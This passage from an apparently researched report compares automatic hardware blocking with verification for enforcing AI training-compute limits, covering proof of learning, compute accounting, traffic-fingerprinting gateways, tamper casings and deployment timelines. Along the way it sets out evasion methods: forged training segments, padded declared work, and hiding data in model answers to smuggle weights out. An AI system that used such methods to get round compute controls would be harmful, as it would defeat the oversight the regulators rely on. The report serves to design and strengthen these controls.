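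Shavit's remedy is to start every run from numbers that a known generator produces from a short seed, so that the regulator can reproduce them. The operator would then have to invent one segment that leads from a genuine random start to the partly trained model. In a record of 20,000 segments, 300 random checks would have only a 1.5% chance of including that segment. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that need little computation and cover every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the parameters.

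Choi and others proposed defences against forgery in 2023 and tested them in a limited way. One is to shuffle the training data in a verifiably random order, which defeats any forgery that depends on a carefully arranged sequence. Another relies on models doing unusually well on data they have just seen, so each checkpoint should do unusually well on the data recorded immediately before it. Shuffling in advance doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data during the run. This is a serious gap because developers use reinforcement learning widely.

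An operator could also declare a program that copies a finished model hidden in the "training data" over the old parameters. A re-run would then match the record, even though no training took place. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to submit the program in standard parts, so the regulator can replace the part that calculates the parameter changes with a version known to be correct.

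All these tests are rules of thumb, and researchers have already found forgeries that get past the original proof of learning. The regulator's one advantage is that the operator must commit to its record before it knows which tests the regulator will use.

Shavit proposes protecting trade secrets by running the checks on a small "trusted cluster" with no outside connection. The operator first gives the regulator only hashes of the record. Later it brings the record itself into the cluster, which confirms that the hashes match, re-runs the chosen segments and reports whether they passed. In Baker and colleagues' version, the regulator supplies and secures the machines, while the operator controls what information leaves the room.

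### When an honest re-run doesn't match

Computers round floating-point numbers, so the order of a calculation can change the answer. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first makes the total 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Chips split up long sums in different ways, and training carries the differences forward from step to step. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on repeating GPU work on an ordinary processor, gives an example in which one Nvidia chip returns 0 and another returns 0.0020.

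A regulator can allow for this by accepting any result within a set distance of the recorded checkpoint. The tolerance must be wide enough for honest operators but too narrow for forgers to exploit. Baker and colleagues report that in some of the 2023 training experiments, random hardware variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. *Hawkeye* describes an alternative from 2024, which is to round intermediate results so that small errors don't build up.

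Removing the differences altogether would be better, and this looks increasingly realistic. *RESOLVE* (2026), a tool for validating GPU kernels, rejects any kernel that gives different outputs for the same input. Its developers found that correct kernels rarely do this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that many inference systems already give results that are identical to the last bit when the hardware, kernels and batch size are the same. It adds that DeepSeek has published kernels whose results don't depend on how the system groups users' requests, apparently with little loss of speed.

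The regulator then needs either the same type of chip or an exact imitation of it. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites an open-source simulator, MMA-Sim, that reproduces the matrix instructions of ten generations of Nvidia and AMD chips bit for bit. But an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that emulating an AI chip takes around 10,000 times as long as running it, so a simulator could check single operations but not whole segments.

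### One statement from thousands of receipts

If the regulator trusts the guarantee processors, the signed receipts are enough and nobody has to re-run the training. O'Gara and colleagues add that the regulator should receive each device's public key before any measurements begin.

A full set of receipts would reveal a lot about how a developer trains its models, which is why Petrie and colleagues would have the devices combine them into a single claim. With the logs described earlier, this could work as follows:

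1. At the end of the run, each guarantee processor signs its log of counts, together with a hash of the finished model.
2. One guarantee processor collects the logs and checks the signatures. It also checks that every device is running approved software.
3. It merges the logs, keeping the highest count for each chip, and adds up the counts.
4. It compares the total with the limit and signs a short statement that the model with this hash took less than 10^25 FLOP.
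5. The regulator checks that one signature. It doesn't see the logs or the total.

For the lawful run, each of the 10,000 chips would contribute about 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The regulator would learn that the total was below 10^25 FLOP but not that the developer was only 4% under the limit.

The software should issue such statements only for limits written into the rule. If the regulator could choose any limit and ask repeatedly, it could halve the range of possible totals with each answer. After ten answers, it would know the total to within about 10^22 FLOP.

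The regulator can't check the sum, so it depends entirely on the software that adds it up and on the security of the keys. This is one reason Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source. They also envisage a broader statement that no model above the threshold has ever been trained on a particular set of devices. To support that statement, the devices would have to combine the logs from every job, including any that the operator would prefer to leave out.

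### The cost of zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, an operator could use one to prove that it had carried out a particular training computation correctly. The regulator could check the proof without trusting the operator's chips or re-running the training.

The obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proof. In 2023 Shavit judged that cryptographic proofs were very inefficient and could not yet cover the training of leading models. Two years later, O'Gara and colleagues still listed large-scale cryptographic proofs as an open research question. If a proof took ten times as much computation as the training, proving the 87-day run in the earlier example would take almost two and a half years on the same cluster. Even a proof that doubled the total computation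 would add far more than the few per cent that developers might tolerate.

Petrie and Aarne use the term more loosely, calling the guarantee processor's automatic check a "hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof" because the regulator sees only the result. This kind of proof adds little computation, but unlike a cryptographic proof, it can be forged by anyone who extracts the device's key.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

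An operator can prove what its declared jobs were and still have run an undeclared one. Compute accounting addresses this by comparing the declared work with the total work the chips could have done.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and runs them at 40% of that speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds). The chips perform 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the operator can explain only 60% of this, the remaining 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is enough for a run that breaks a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

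The tolerable gap shrinks as the cluster grows and time passes, because an operator could spread a hidden run over many months. The table shows the unexplained share of computing that would be enough for one 10^25 FLOP run at the same speed.

| Number of chips | Over 90 days | Over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 | 3.2% | 0.79% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32% | 0.079% |

With trustworthy chips, the receipts record how much computation each job took. The remaining risk is that the operator deletes some of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip count its receipts in storage that the operator can't alter, so if a chip has issued 57 receipts, the operator must produce all 57. The chip could also slow down unless the regulator regularly confirms receiving them.

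Without such chips, the regulator has to estimate the total from outside. Baker and colleagues work out three ways to do this.

The simplest method is to count the hours during which the chips were active, for instance with an electricity meter on each server, and assume that the declared work ran efficiently. In the example, the cluster has 21.6 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, each chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, so declared work of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP accounts for all of them. But if the operator secretly reaches 50%, it can finish that work in 17.3 million chip-hours. The remaining 4.3 million are enough for another 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and within four months the hidden total would pass 10^25 FLOP.

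The regulator could assume 50% to be safe, but an honest operator that reached only 40% would then have 20% of its time unexplained. Estimates from similar workloads and models of the hardware would narrow the range, and the regulator could help slower operators improve their software.

The number of operations can also be estimated from power use, but on current evidence this gives only a loose bound. The total also includes recalculation done to save memory. The regulator would have to limit how much recalculation operators may do, because otherwise operators could pass off hidden work as recalculation.

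The third way is to compare each chip's power use or data traffic over time with the pattern expected from its declared job, much as Kimpson's current detector does. This could expose an operator that improved its efficiency without disclosing it, since the new method would probably change the pattern.

An operator could also fill the gap by declaring work it never did. It might declare the same job twice, or submit a program padded with useless calculations and skip them in the real run. Baker and colleagues would check for duplicate jobs and inspect programs for unused calculations, though they consider padding the hardest of these tricks to catch. For inference, the regulator could ask for intermediate results as well as answers, because an operator might be able to predict the answers without running the whole model.

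Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the same approach as a register of chip activity. The regulator confirms enough of the entries, by partial re-running or with workload classifiers, to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart point out that this is difficult to show with most classification methods. As the table shows, a method with a 5% margin of error could be good enough for 10,000 chips over a year but would be useless for 100,000.

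### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

Much of the work an operator must account for is inference. In a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Cankaya and colleagues propose recording hashes of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator couldn't then invent or alter its record of customers' questions and the model's answers.

Recording the traffic inside the building would be much harder than recording it at the boundary. According to Baker and colleagues, a tap on a single link between servers could fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, which is 100 gigabytes a second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the total traffic across the boundary is about 40 gigabytes a second for 100,000 chips serving customers at full capacity.

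Their gateway handles each packet, or small unit of network data, as follows:

1. It receives the packet at a point where the outside encryption has been removed.
2. It overwrites parts of the address information that the operator could use to hide a message, such as arbitrary port numbers. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message.
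3. A processor that the regulator trusts calculates a hash of the contents, usually for a group of packets, and sends it to the regulator.
4. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in the fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the regulator. The operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving.
5. Later, the regulator picks some of the hashes. The operator takes the matching questions and answers to a secure verification cluster, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same hashes.

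Each side supplies some of the components and uses splitters to check the other's, so the two sides don't have to agree on a processor that both trust. To generate the random numbers, each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.

Each hash has to cover enough text that the regulator can't work out the answers from it. If a hash covered a single token, the regulator could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and look for the match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend grouping at least ten tokens, or hashing many packets together.

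Even in the worst case considered, storage would cost an estimated less than 1% of the cost of a data centre that size. The operator would store 1.26 billion gigabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. The number of checks is also modest. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of detecting at least one of them.

These figures are estimates, because nobody has built the gateway. A Python simulation processed about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for the estimated traffic. Other groups have built equipment that cleans packets in a similar way at 100 gigabits a second, so speed is probably not the main problem. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

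A greater weakness is that the operator can hide data in the model's answers. If the verification cluster tolerates small numerical differences, the operator can vary word choices slightly to carry about 0.1 bits per token. In a cluster of 200,000 chips, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. With 10,000 chips, a 500-gigabyte model would take about 23 days. Exact re-running would close most of this channel, so recent progress on repeatable inference is especially valuable.

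The gateway also doesn't detect training. It makes a forbidden model harder to get out of the building, but the operator breaks a compute limit as soon as training passes the threshold. If the operator used the forbidden model to answer customers, the answers wouldn't match a re-run of the declared model. But the operator could keep the forbidden model inside and use it on a problem whose solution fits in a short message. The regulator therefore still needs compute accounting, and the fingerprints make the declared inference in those accounts harder to fake. The building must also have no other communication channel, including radio and its power lines.

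### Cloud providers and employees as witnesses

In domestic regulation, a third party may already be able to check an operator's claim. Many developers rent their chips, and Petrie and Aarne note that a cloud provider could act as a trusted intermediary and verify how its customers use them. Besides the chips' telemetry, the provider has billing records, which are usually by the chip-hour. It could tell from its invoices alone that a customer who rented 1,000 H100s for a month couldn't have trained a model with 10^25 FLOP on them.

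Baker and colleagues suggest making providers report suspected violations. A report would implicate the customer, and a failure to report would suggest that the provider was involved. If a developer divided its work among several providers, the regulator would have to combine those providers' records. Providers are also unreliable sources on their own training runs, and Petrie and Aarne doubt that rival states could find an intermediary they would all trust with such detailed access.

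For treaties, Baker and colleagues recommend using several independent kinds of evidence. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network
- physical sensors, combined with partial re-running
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

Layers of checks are fully effective together only if each one covers every way of cheating. Three such layers, each with an independent 70% chance of detecting a violation, would miss only 2.7% of violations. But if re-running catches 95% of false declarations and compute accounting catches only half of hidden runs, a sensible violator will hide the run, so the chance of detection is 50%.

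The human layers of verification rely on how many people would have to keep a violation secret. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues propose that operators regularly send employees to an office that the regulator controls, so that a visit doesn't mark anyone as an informer. There the employees could check the company's declarations against what they know. An engineer who had worked on a large training run would notice if the declarations omitted it.

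These programmes need no new hardware and could start soon, whereas Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the technical layers until research has advanced much further. But a government could assign a forbidden run to a small, loyal team, and that team could shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

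## How hard is each approach to build, and how long would it take?

Verification would be easier to build than blocking and could start sooner, because people and external sensors can do part of the work while engineers develop the hardware. Blocking has to wait for the hardware. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that new firmware, or hardware added to existing chips, could be in use within two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. New chips with the hardware built in would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI development.

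### What each approach needs

The table compares the two by component. A dash means that the approach adds nothing to what both need.

| Component | Both need | Only blocking needs | Only verification needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted measurement | An honest record of each chip's work | A count that is up to date during the run | Evidence that covers all chip time, including idle time |
| Control over the chip | – | A way to cut off data or instructions in real time | – |
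| Automated judgement | Software that adds up the records | Automatic decisions that are almost never wrong | Auditors who can settle doubtful cases |
| Physical protection | Protected keys and a sealed casing | A casing that disables the chip when someone breaks in | Inspectors who look for broken seals |
| Updates | Signed software | A way to force operators to install new rules | – |
| Regulator's staff and facilities | Staff who maintain the rules and keys | A licensing service with almost no interruptions | Inspectors, secure places for re-running work, and penalties that bite |

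Both approaches need trusted measurement, a problem nobody has fully solved. For example, Baker and colleagues describe certificates that a chip's own system software issues for each workload. These are reliable only if the chip checks that it is starting up with approved software and any tampering with that check leaves a trace. Hardware makers' earlier attempts to provide this had flaws that attackers could exploit.

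Automated judgement has to be much more accurate for blocking than for verification. Suppose each chip's guarantee processor wrongly reports a violation once in a million days of operation. A training run on 100,000 chips would then produce a false report about every ten days. Under verification, an auditor would investigate each report while training continued, whereas blocking would stop the whole run each time.

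Blocking may also need very fast updates. In a February 2025 talk, Davidad suggested that the authorities should be able to change the rules roughly every ten minutes, so they could respond to an AI emergency. Somebody would have to run the signing service day and night.

He divided the hardware into six parts: a casing with sensors, electronic noise to mask leaks, a mechanism that disables the chip, a processor that applies the rules, a receiver for new rules, and encrypted links between chips. He said that not all of them were completely solved. Verification can work without the disabling mechanism and the fast receiver.

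Davidad was more confident about the software. He said a US military research programme showed between 2013 and 2017 that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs by mathematically proving its properties. He expected AI to make such proofs much cheaper. He was less sure that anyone could secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attack, which automatic blocking depends on more than proof by the operator does.

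Verification needs a larger organisation than automatic blocking does. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals and found that seven use on-site inspectors, five use tamper-proof cameras and three re-run declared work. Four include some form of kill switch. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires continuous on-site verification of all chip use at declared sites.

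If that meant two inspectors on duty at all hours, each site would need about ten, since it takes about five people to staff one post around the clock. A hundred sites would need about 1,000 inspectors, more than three times as many as the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Lowering the compute limit would add to the cost, because more operators would have enough chips to break it.

Re-running work takes less equipment. In the earlier example, 1,000 H100s needed about four days to check a run of nearly 10^25 FLOP, so they could check almost 90 such runs a year. The regulator would also need secure premises for the chips, and staff whom the operators would trust with their trade secrets.

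Engineers can't supply the penalties. The members of a treaty would have to agree on sanctions that a powerful state would take seriously.

### The FlexHEG roadmap

Petrie and Aarne planned a research programme for a group outside the chip companies. It has four projects:

| Project | Person-years | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 | Adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centres |
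| Guarantee processor | 12–44 | Assess existing network cards (2–4), then design an open-source processor (10–40) |
| Compute graph | about 24 | Create a language and checks for logging operations (20), and tools that translate chip code into it (4) |
| Automated checks | 14 or more | Write basic checks, such as FLOP totals (4), and explore harder ones, such as detecting reinforcement learning (10 or more) |

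The total is 52 to 92 person-years, or more if the advanced checks prove difficult. A compute limit needs only the basic checks, so building it would take at least 10 fewer person-years. These figures exclude the work of combining the four parts and testing the complete system against attackers.

Petrie and Aarne put the budget at $10 million to $100 million. If a person-year costs $300,000 (an illustrative assumption), the listed work would cost about $16 million to $28 million. The rest of the budget would have to cover test chips, security testing and integration.

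An essay published by the American think tank IFP gives a similar figure, about $30 million over three years. That money would pay for a mature prototype tested in realistic conditions, which industry would then develop into a product. The similar figure is only weak confirmation, because the essay's author also worked on the FlexHEG reports.

Both budgets are small compared with the cost of a large AI data centre. Even so, the IFP essay argues that companies are unlikely to develop the technology by themselves, because none has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives.

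Some of the work could build on existing designs. Petrie and colleagues suggest extending OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source security processors, and using ordinary seals and cameras to protect chips already in data centres. They also suggest checking whether processors inside current AI hardware could serve as the guarantee processor after a firmware update.

The roadmap's estimates fit verification better than blocking, because the enclosure it plans only has to show that someone has tampered with the chip. Petrie and Aarne gave tamper-responsive protection a lower priority, partly because they expected companies to develop it anyway to protect their models from theft. An enclosure that could stop a state from openly breaking in might need a separate project, perhaps run by governments with access to secret research, and Petrie and Aarne didn't estimate how many person-years it would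 take. The roadmap does include part of what blocking needs, an interlock in the network card.

Tamper-responsive casings already exist for smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne found four products, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US security standard FIPS-140. But an AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Air or liquid has to carry that heat away without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools.

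Repairs are another difficulty. Cankaya and colleagues use data from Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a sealed server with eight chips would fail about once every eight and a half months, and a sealed rack with 72 chips about once a month. A restart would fix some of these failures, but others would require a technician to open the casing.

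Under verification, an inspector could watch a repair and fit a new seal afterwards. But a tamper-responsive casing would react to a repair as it would to an attack. Designers could include spare chips so that the casing need not be opened when one fails, or put each chip in its own casing so that a failure affects only that chip. Individual casings would take longer to develop because they would have to fit each type of chip closely.

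### The cost of encryption

The size of the casing also determines how much data the chips have to encrypt. Data that stays inside needs no encryption, but data that leaves it does. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100 in three steps:

1. Encrypting one byte with a standard method, AES-256, takes roughly 50 simple operations. Adding a code that reveals any alteration brings the total to about 75.
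2. The chip's NVLink connections to neighbouring chips carry up to 900 billion bytes per second. Encrypting all of this takes 75 × 900 billion, or 6.75 × 10^13 operations per second.
3. The H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit integers, so the encryption would use about 3% of its computing power.

The same calculation for other connections gives:

| Traffic | Bytes per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
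|---|---|---|
| To the wider network | 128 billion | 0.5% |
| To neighbouring chips | 900 billion | 3% |
| To the chip's memory | 3,000 billion | 11% |

A casing avoids the 11% loss of speed from encrypting memory traffic if it encloses the whole accelerator, including the memory, but not if it encloses only the processor. If the chips did the encryption themselves, the 87-day run in the earlier example would take about three days longer with encrypted NVLink traffic and about 11 days longer with encrypted memory traffic.

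As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers would accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level political support. By that standard, encrypting the links between chips would be acceptable if regulations required it, but encrypting memory would need high-level political support.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits could do the work more efficiently. Modern network cards already encrypt data as it passes through, but only at up to about 100 billion bytes per second, a ninth of the NVLink figure. A slower guarantee processor could instead check the authenticity of randomly chosen data, which would take a small fraction of the processing power.

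Nvidia has since built this kind of encryption into a product. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, including all NVLink traffic. Encryption speed therefore looks like a much smaller obstacle than it did in 2025. To enforce a compute limit, the guarantee processors would still have to control the keys, so that the owner couldn't connect chips without the processors detecting it.

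### What prototypes have demonstrated

Prototypes for verification are further along than those for blocking. Researchers have detected hidden training on real chips, but they have tested only separate parts of a blocking system. None of the prototypes described here has stopped a real training run for exceeding a compute limit.

The most complete test of verification is in Tom Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026). His detector used an ordinary commercial current probe. It found all 188 hidden training episodes every time, even when Kimpson varied its sensitivity and, separately, the number of suspicious readings needed to raise an alarm.

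The equipment would be awkward to scale up if the regulator kept all the data. Each probe takes about 200,000 two-byte readings a second, so 10,000 probes would produce about 4 gigabytes a second. But the detector reduces every five seconds of readings to 25 numbers. A processor beside each probe could calculate those numbers and discard most of the raw data, although the regulator might want to keep a sample for later checks.

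The classifiers described earlier, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, also detected training on real chips. Like Kimpson's detector, they don't count a model's total FLOP.

Cankaya and colleagues have tested their data-centre gateway only in a software simulation. They say a useful demonstration would need just one server to answer questions, a gateway made with reprogrammable chips, and another server to check the answers. To show that a full-size version could keep up, they cite a Google system in which one ordinary server processes 37 gigabits of network traffic a second. At that rate, about nine servers could handle the estimated traffic of a 100,000-chip data centre, but the gateway might need more servers because it does more to each packet.

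One tamper response tested for blocking is to destroy the chip. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, described experiments with such a device on the Nvidia P100, an older data-centre chip. Some arrangements destroyed the chip and others left it intact. The tests required permits and licensed specialists, and the device isn't yet safe to ship or install in an ordinary data centre. They demonstrated only the last step of a tamper-responsive casing, destroying the chip, and the project still has to combine the device with sensors that detect tampering.

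Other parts of blocking are less advanced. Ma and colleagues tested their throttling circuits in simulation. Petrie's design for thousands of embedded off-switches uses standard circuit components, and chip designers routinely add blocks made by other companies. But the switches have to be part of the chip from the start, so nobody can add them to existing hardware. Ansari reports that as of April 2026, nobody had manufactured these off-switches or FlexHEG, or tested either one against physical attack.

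### Ansari's readiness ratings

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 hardware-level mechanisms and rates each on a four-point scale, adapted from the technology readiness levels that engineers use:

- "Currently deployable" means that a working prototype or a production system exists.
- "Near-term" means that the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.
- "Requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype.
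- "Speculative" means that it is a concept with no clear way to build it.

The table below sorts the most relevant ratings by approach. Some mechanisms have different ratings for different versions.

| Rating | Verification | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Physical inspection; rough power monitoring; workload classification with a cooperative operator | Refusal of service by cloud companies |
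| Near-term | Workload classification that withstands evasion; attestation using commercial security features | Limits on cluster size imposed from outside the chip |
| Requires R&D | Proof of training; FlexHEG receipts; attestation that withstands a hostile state | Off-switches in the chip; remote disablement; licences enforced by the chip |
| Speculative | – | Network limits built into chips; joint approval of each training run by several parties |

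On-chip compute metering, which both approaches could use, requires R&D. The only form of blocking that is ready now depends on a cloud company refusing to serve a customer, so it doesn't work against an operator that owns its chips.

Verification's lead over automatic blocking is smaller for treaties than the table suggests. Inspectors can already enter a building, but they can't tell from looking at the chips how much computation a model took. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty, including proof of training and on-chip metering as well as off-switches, are also the least mature. Verification is easier for domestic regulators because they can often get records from cloud companies.

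The ratings are Ansari's own judgement, based on literature published between 2022 and 2026, and no panel of experts reviewed them. Ansari rated the most advanced public version of each mechanism and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Secret work by governments or chip companies may be further along.

Some ratings may also soon be out of date. Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion, but the 2026 experiments have begun to do that. If the IFP programme succeeded, FlexHEG would move up from "requires R&D" to "near-term".

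### How long deployment would take

Firmware would be the quickest way to add protection to the chips themselves. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control processors each, and some of these have access to the whole chip, including its memory. But chips with secure start-up accept only firmware their manufacturer has signed, so this route needs the manufacturer's help.

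An outside group could instead develop a replacement network card. That might be the only practical option for countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest chips. The data centres' owners would still have to install the cards.

The estimate of two to four years covers both routes and assumes that integration is straightforward. If it isn't, the new functions have to wait for chip designers to build them in. Petrie and Aarne add two periods to estimate how long that would take:

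- Designers would need one to four years to change all the leading chips.
- After a new generation is launched, it takes 2.7 to 3.9 years for the old one to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development, according to the research group Epoch AI.

The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturers start serious work. If they started in January 2027, protected chips would take over between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034. The second period would be longer if companies bought new chips more slowly.

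Ansari cites a similar estimate for on-chip mechanisms of 18 months to 4 years of development followed by 4 years of deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. Onni Aarne worked on both estimates, so they aren't independent.

Petrie and Aarne chose their 2027 target because of the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. The project will very probably miss that date, so many of those data centres will open without FlexHEG.

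A delay could also weaken regulators' influence over chip design, which depends on there being few manufacturers. Ansari estimates that this influence could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or about 2036 on optimistic ones, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers get better at training models on scattered hardware. If development began in 2026 and took the full eight years, it would finish in 2034, between those dates.

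Even after the leading companies switch to new chips, someone could still use old ones to exceed a fixed limit. The 10,000 H100s that exceed the limit in the earlier example are about 0.05% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Built-in hardware can't enforce such a limit until the older chips wear out or someone retrofits, monitors or removes them.

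A treaty could require operators to switch those chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes this for any chips whose use the treaty body can't verify well enough, and the body would continually check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider cutting the power to a whole building a reliable last resort. It needs no new chip technology, but it also stops every lawful workload in the building.

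## How does each approach fail?

Automatic blocking does the most harm when it halts lawful work, and it stops nothing once an operator has defeated the hardware. Mistakes do less harm under verification, but it can't stop an operator who no longer fears discovery, and false evidence may go unnoticed for months. Neither approach covers older chips that lack the necessary hardware. Both also become much less useful if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation.

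### Wrong judgements

Suppose operators run 10,000 lawful jobs and an automatic check wrongly flags 306 of them (3.06%). If the chips block automatically, those jobs stop, whereas under verification they continue and the regulator opens 306 inquiries.

The 3.06% is only illustrative. It is how often the classifier in Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* mistook other work in a test set for training. Enforcing a compute limit instead requires telling lawful runs from unlawful ones, and the error rate for that could be much higher or lower.

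If each inquiry takes an auditor two working days, 306 inquiries take 612 days, about a year's work for three people. A regulator could probably staff that. Blocking would need the same reviews, because someone has to decide whether to release each blocked job, and the job would be stopped until then. The check's false-alarm rate would have to be about 300 times lower to halt no more than one lawful job in 10,000.

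The classifier estimates the probability that a job is training, and its user chooses how high that probability must be to trigger an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms to miss less of it, and a cloud company to accept more misses to have fewer false alarms. But a regulator that blocks jobs automatically would, like the cloud company, have to set a high threshold to avoid blocking lawful users, and would then miss more forbidden training.

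Counting operations would cause fewer mistakes than recognising the type of work, because a moderate counting error affects only runs near the limit. Blocking is therefore easier to justify for a simple FLOP limit.

Detectors can also miss violations. Corrupted reference recordings can cause this, as noted earlier, and so can an honest mistake. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, one version of Kimpson's detector with incomplete reference recordings raised no false alarms but missed all 188 episodes of hidden training.

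Testing the detector on known training would expose that fault, because it flagged only 0.17% of such training. But this test can miss other faults. When a small amount of training had contaminated the recordings, the detector still flagged over 99% of ordinary training but completely missed one disguised run. Inspectors should therefore test with disguised training too.

### Covert and open violators

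Petrie and Aarne distinguish operators who would cheat only in secret from those willing to break the rule openly. A company under domestic law would normally cheat only in secret, and could involve only a few trusted employees because others might report it. (Volkswagen's emissions fraud, one of the larger known deceptions of this kind, involved dozens of people.) A state that wants to appear to comply with a treaty must also hide its cheating, but it could assign hundreds of specialists to the task.

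A tamper-evident casing is enough against such operators, because breaking a compute limit takes many chips and an inspector needs to find only one that someone has opened. Suppose an operator tampers with 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, and inspectors examine 50 chips at random. If they always recognise tampering, they have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one opened chip. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance is still 92%, and examining 100 chips would raise it to 99.4%.

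Ansari similarly concludes that even a state with specialised laboratories would find it uneconomic to alter thousands of chips one by one, so the aim should be to make tampering detectable, as in nuclear inspections, rather than impossible. This argument holds only if the state cares about being detected. If it has already announced that it is leaving the treaty, the regulator learns nothing new from broken seals. The same is true of a terrorist group with stolen chips.

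Erasing the chip's secret keys prevents it from signing false receipts, but the chip might still be able to compute. To enforce a limit against someone who breaks it openly, the casing must permanently disable the chip before they reach the parts that apply the limit.

Petrie and Aarne describe casings with a fine conducting mesh in the walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, which triggers the tamper response. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers and sudden temperature changes, and a battery keeps the system running if someone disconnects the power.

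A simpler option is a casing whose physical irregularities determine the chip's secret key, so that damaging the casing destroys the key. The casing needs no battery, but generating the key can take seconds, whereas active sensors respond in milliseconds. Destroying the key disables the chip only if the chip needs data that the key unlocks. An attacker who obtained that data once, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, might be able to use it on every chip.

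There is little public information about how strong the best enclosures are. Nobody has publicly broken the four top-rated products mentioned earlier, although an older IBM device was broken. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

The effectiveness of blocking depends heavily on how much time and how many chips a state would lose in removing the block. If its laboratories could free 20 chips a day, freeing 10,000 would take 500 days. If the tamper response destroyed half the chips they worked on, they would need 20,000 to begin with. At 1,000 chips a day, freeing 10,000 would take only ten days. A tamper-responsive casing would therefore only delay a determined state, and no one outside government can say for how long.

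Ansari also doubts that the thousands of small off-switches proposed by Petrie could resist physical attack if each is limited to 40,000 transistors. Protecting a circuit against attackers who measure its power use takes extra space. But 10,000 switches with 80,000 transistors each would still use only about 1% of an H100's transistors, so the design work is probably the harder problem.

### A flaw shared by every chip

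Physical attacks have to be repeated for each chip or casing, but a software flaw could affect every chip of the same design. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state willing to break a treaty openly could assign thousands of experts to look for such a flaw. Ansari considers the supply chain the more serious route for a state, because a weakness introduced during design or manufacture would affect a whole production run.

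A flaw in the blocking mechanism could remove the limit from an operator's entire fleet at once. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a worse case, in which a state secretly finds a flaw and then refuses to sign any further change to the rules. That state would be the only one free of the limit. This possibility alone might lead important states to reject a treaty based on blocking.

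A flaw could also stop lawful work. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might plant a weakness that lets it shut down a rival's chips, or introduce small errors that are hard to trace. They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Unlike a current probe clamped around a cable, a guarantee processor on the chip's data path could do this kind of damage, even if its stated purpose was only to issue receipts.

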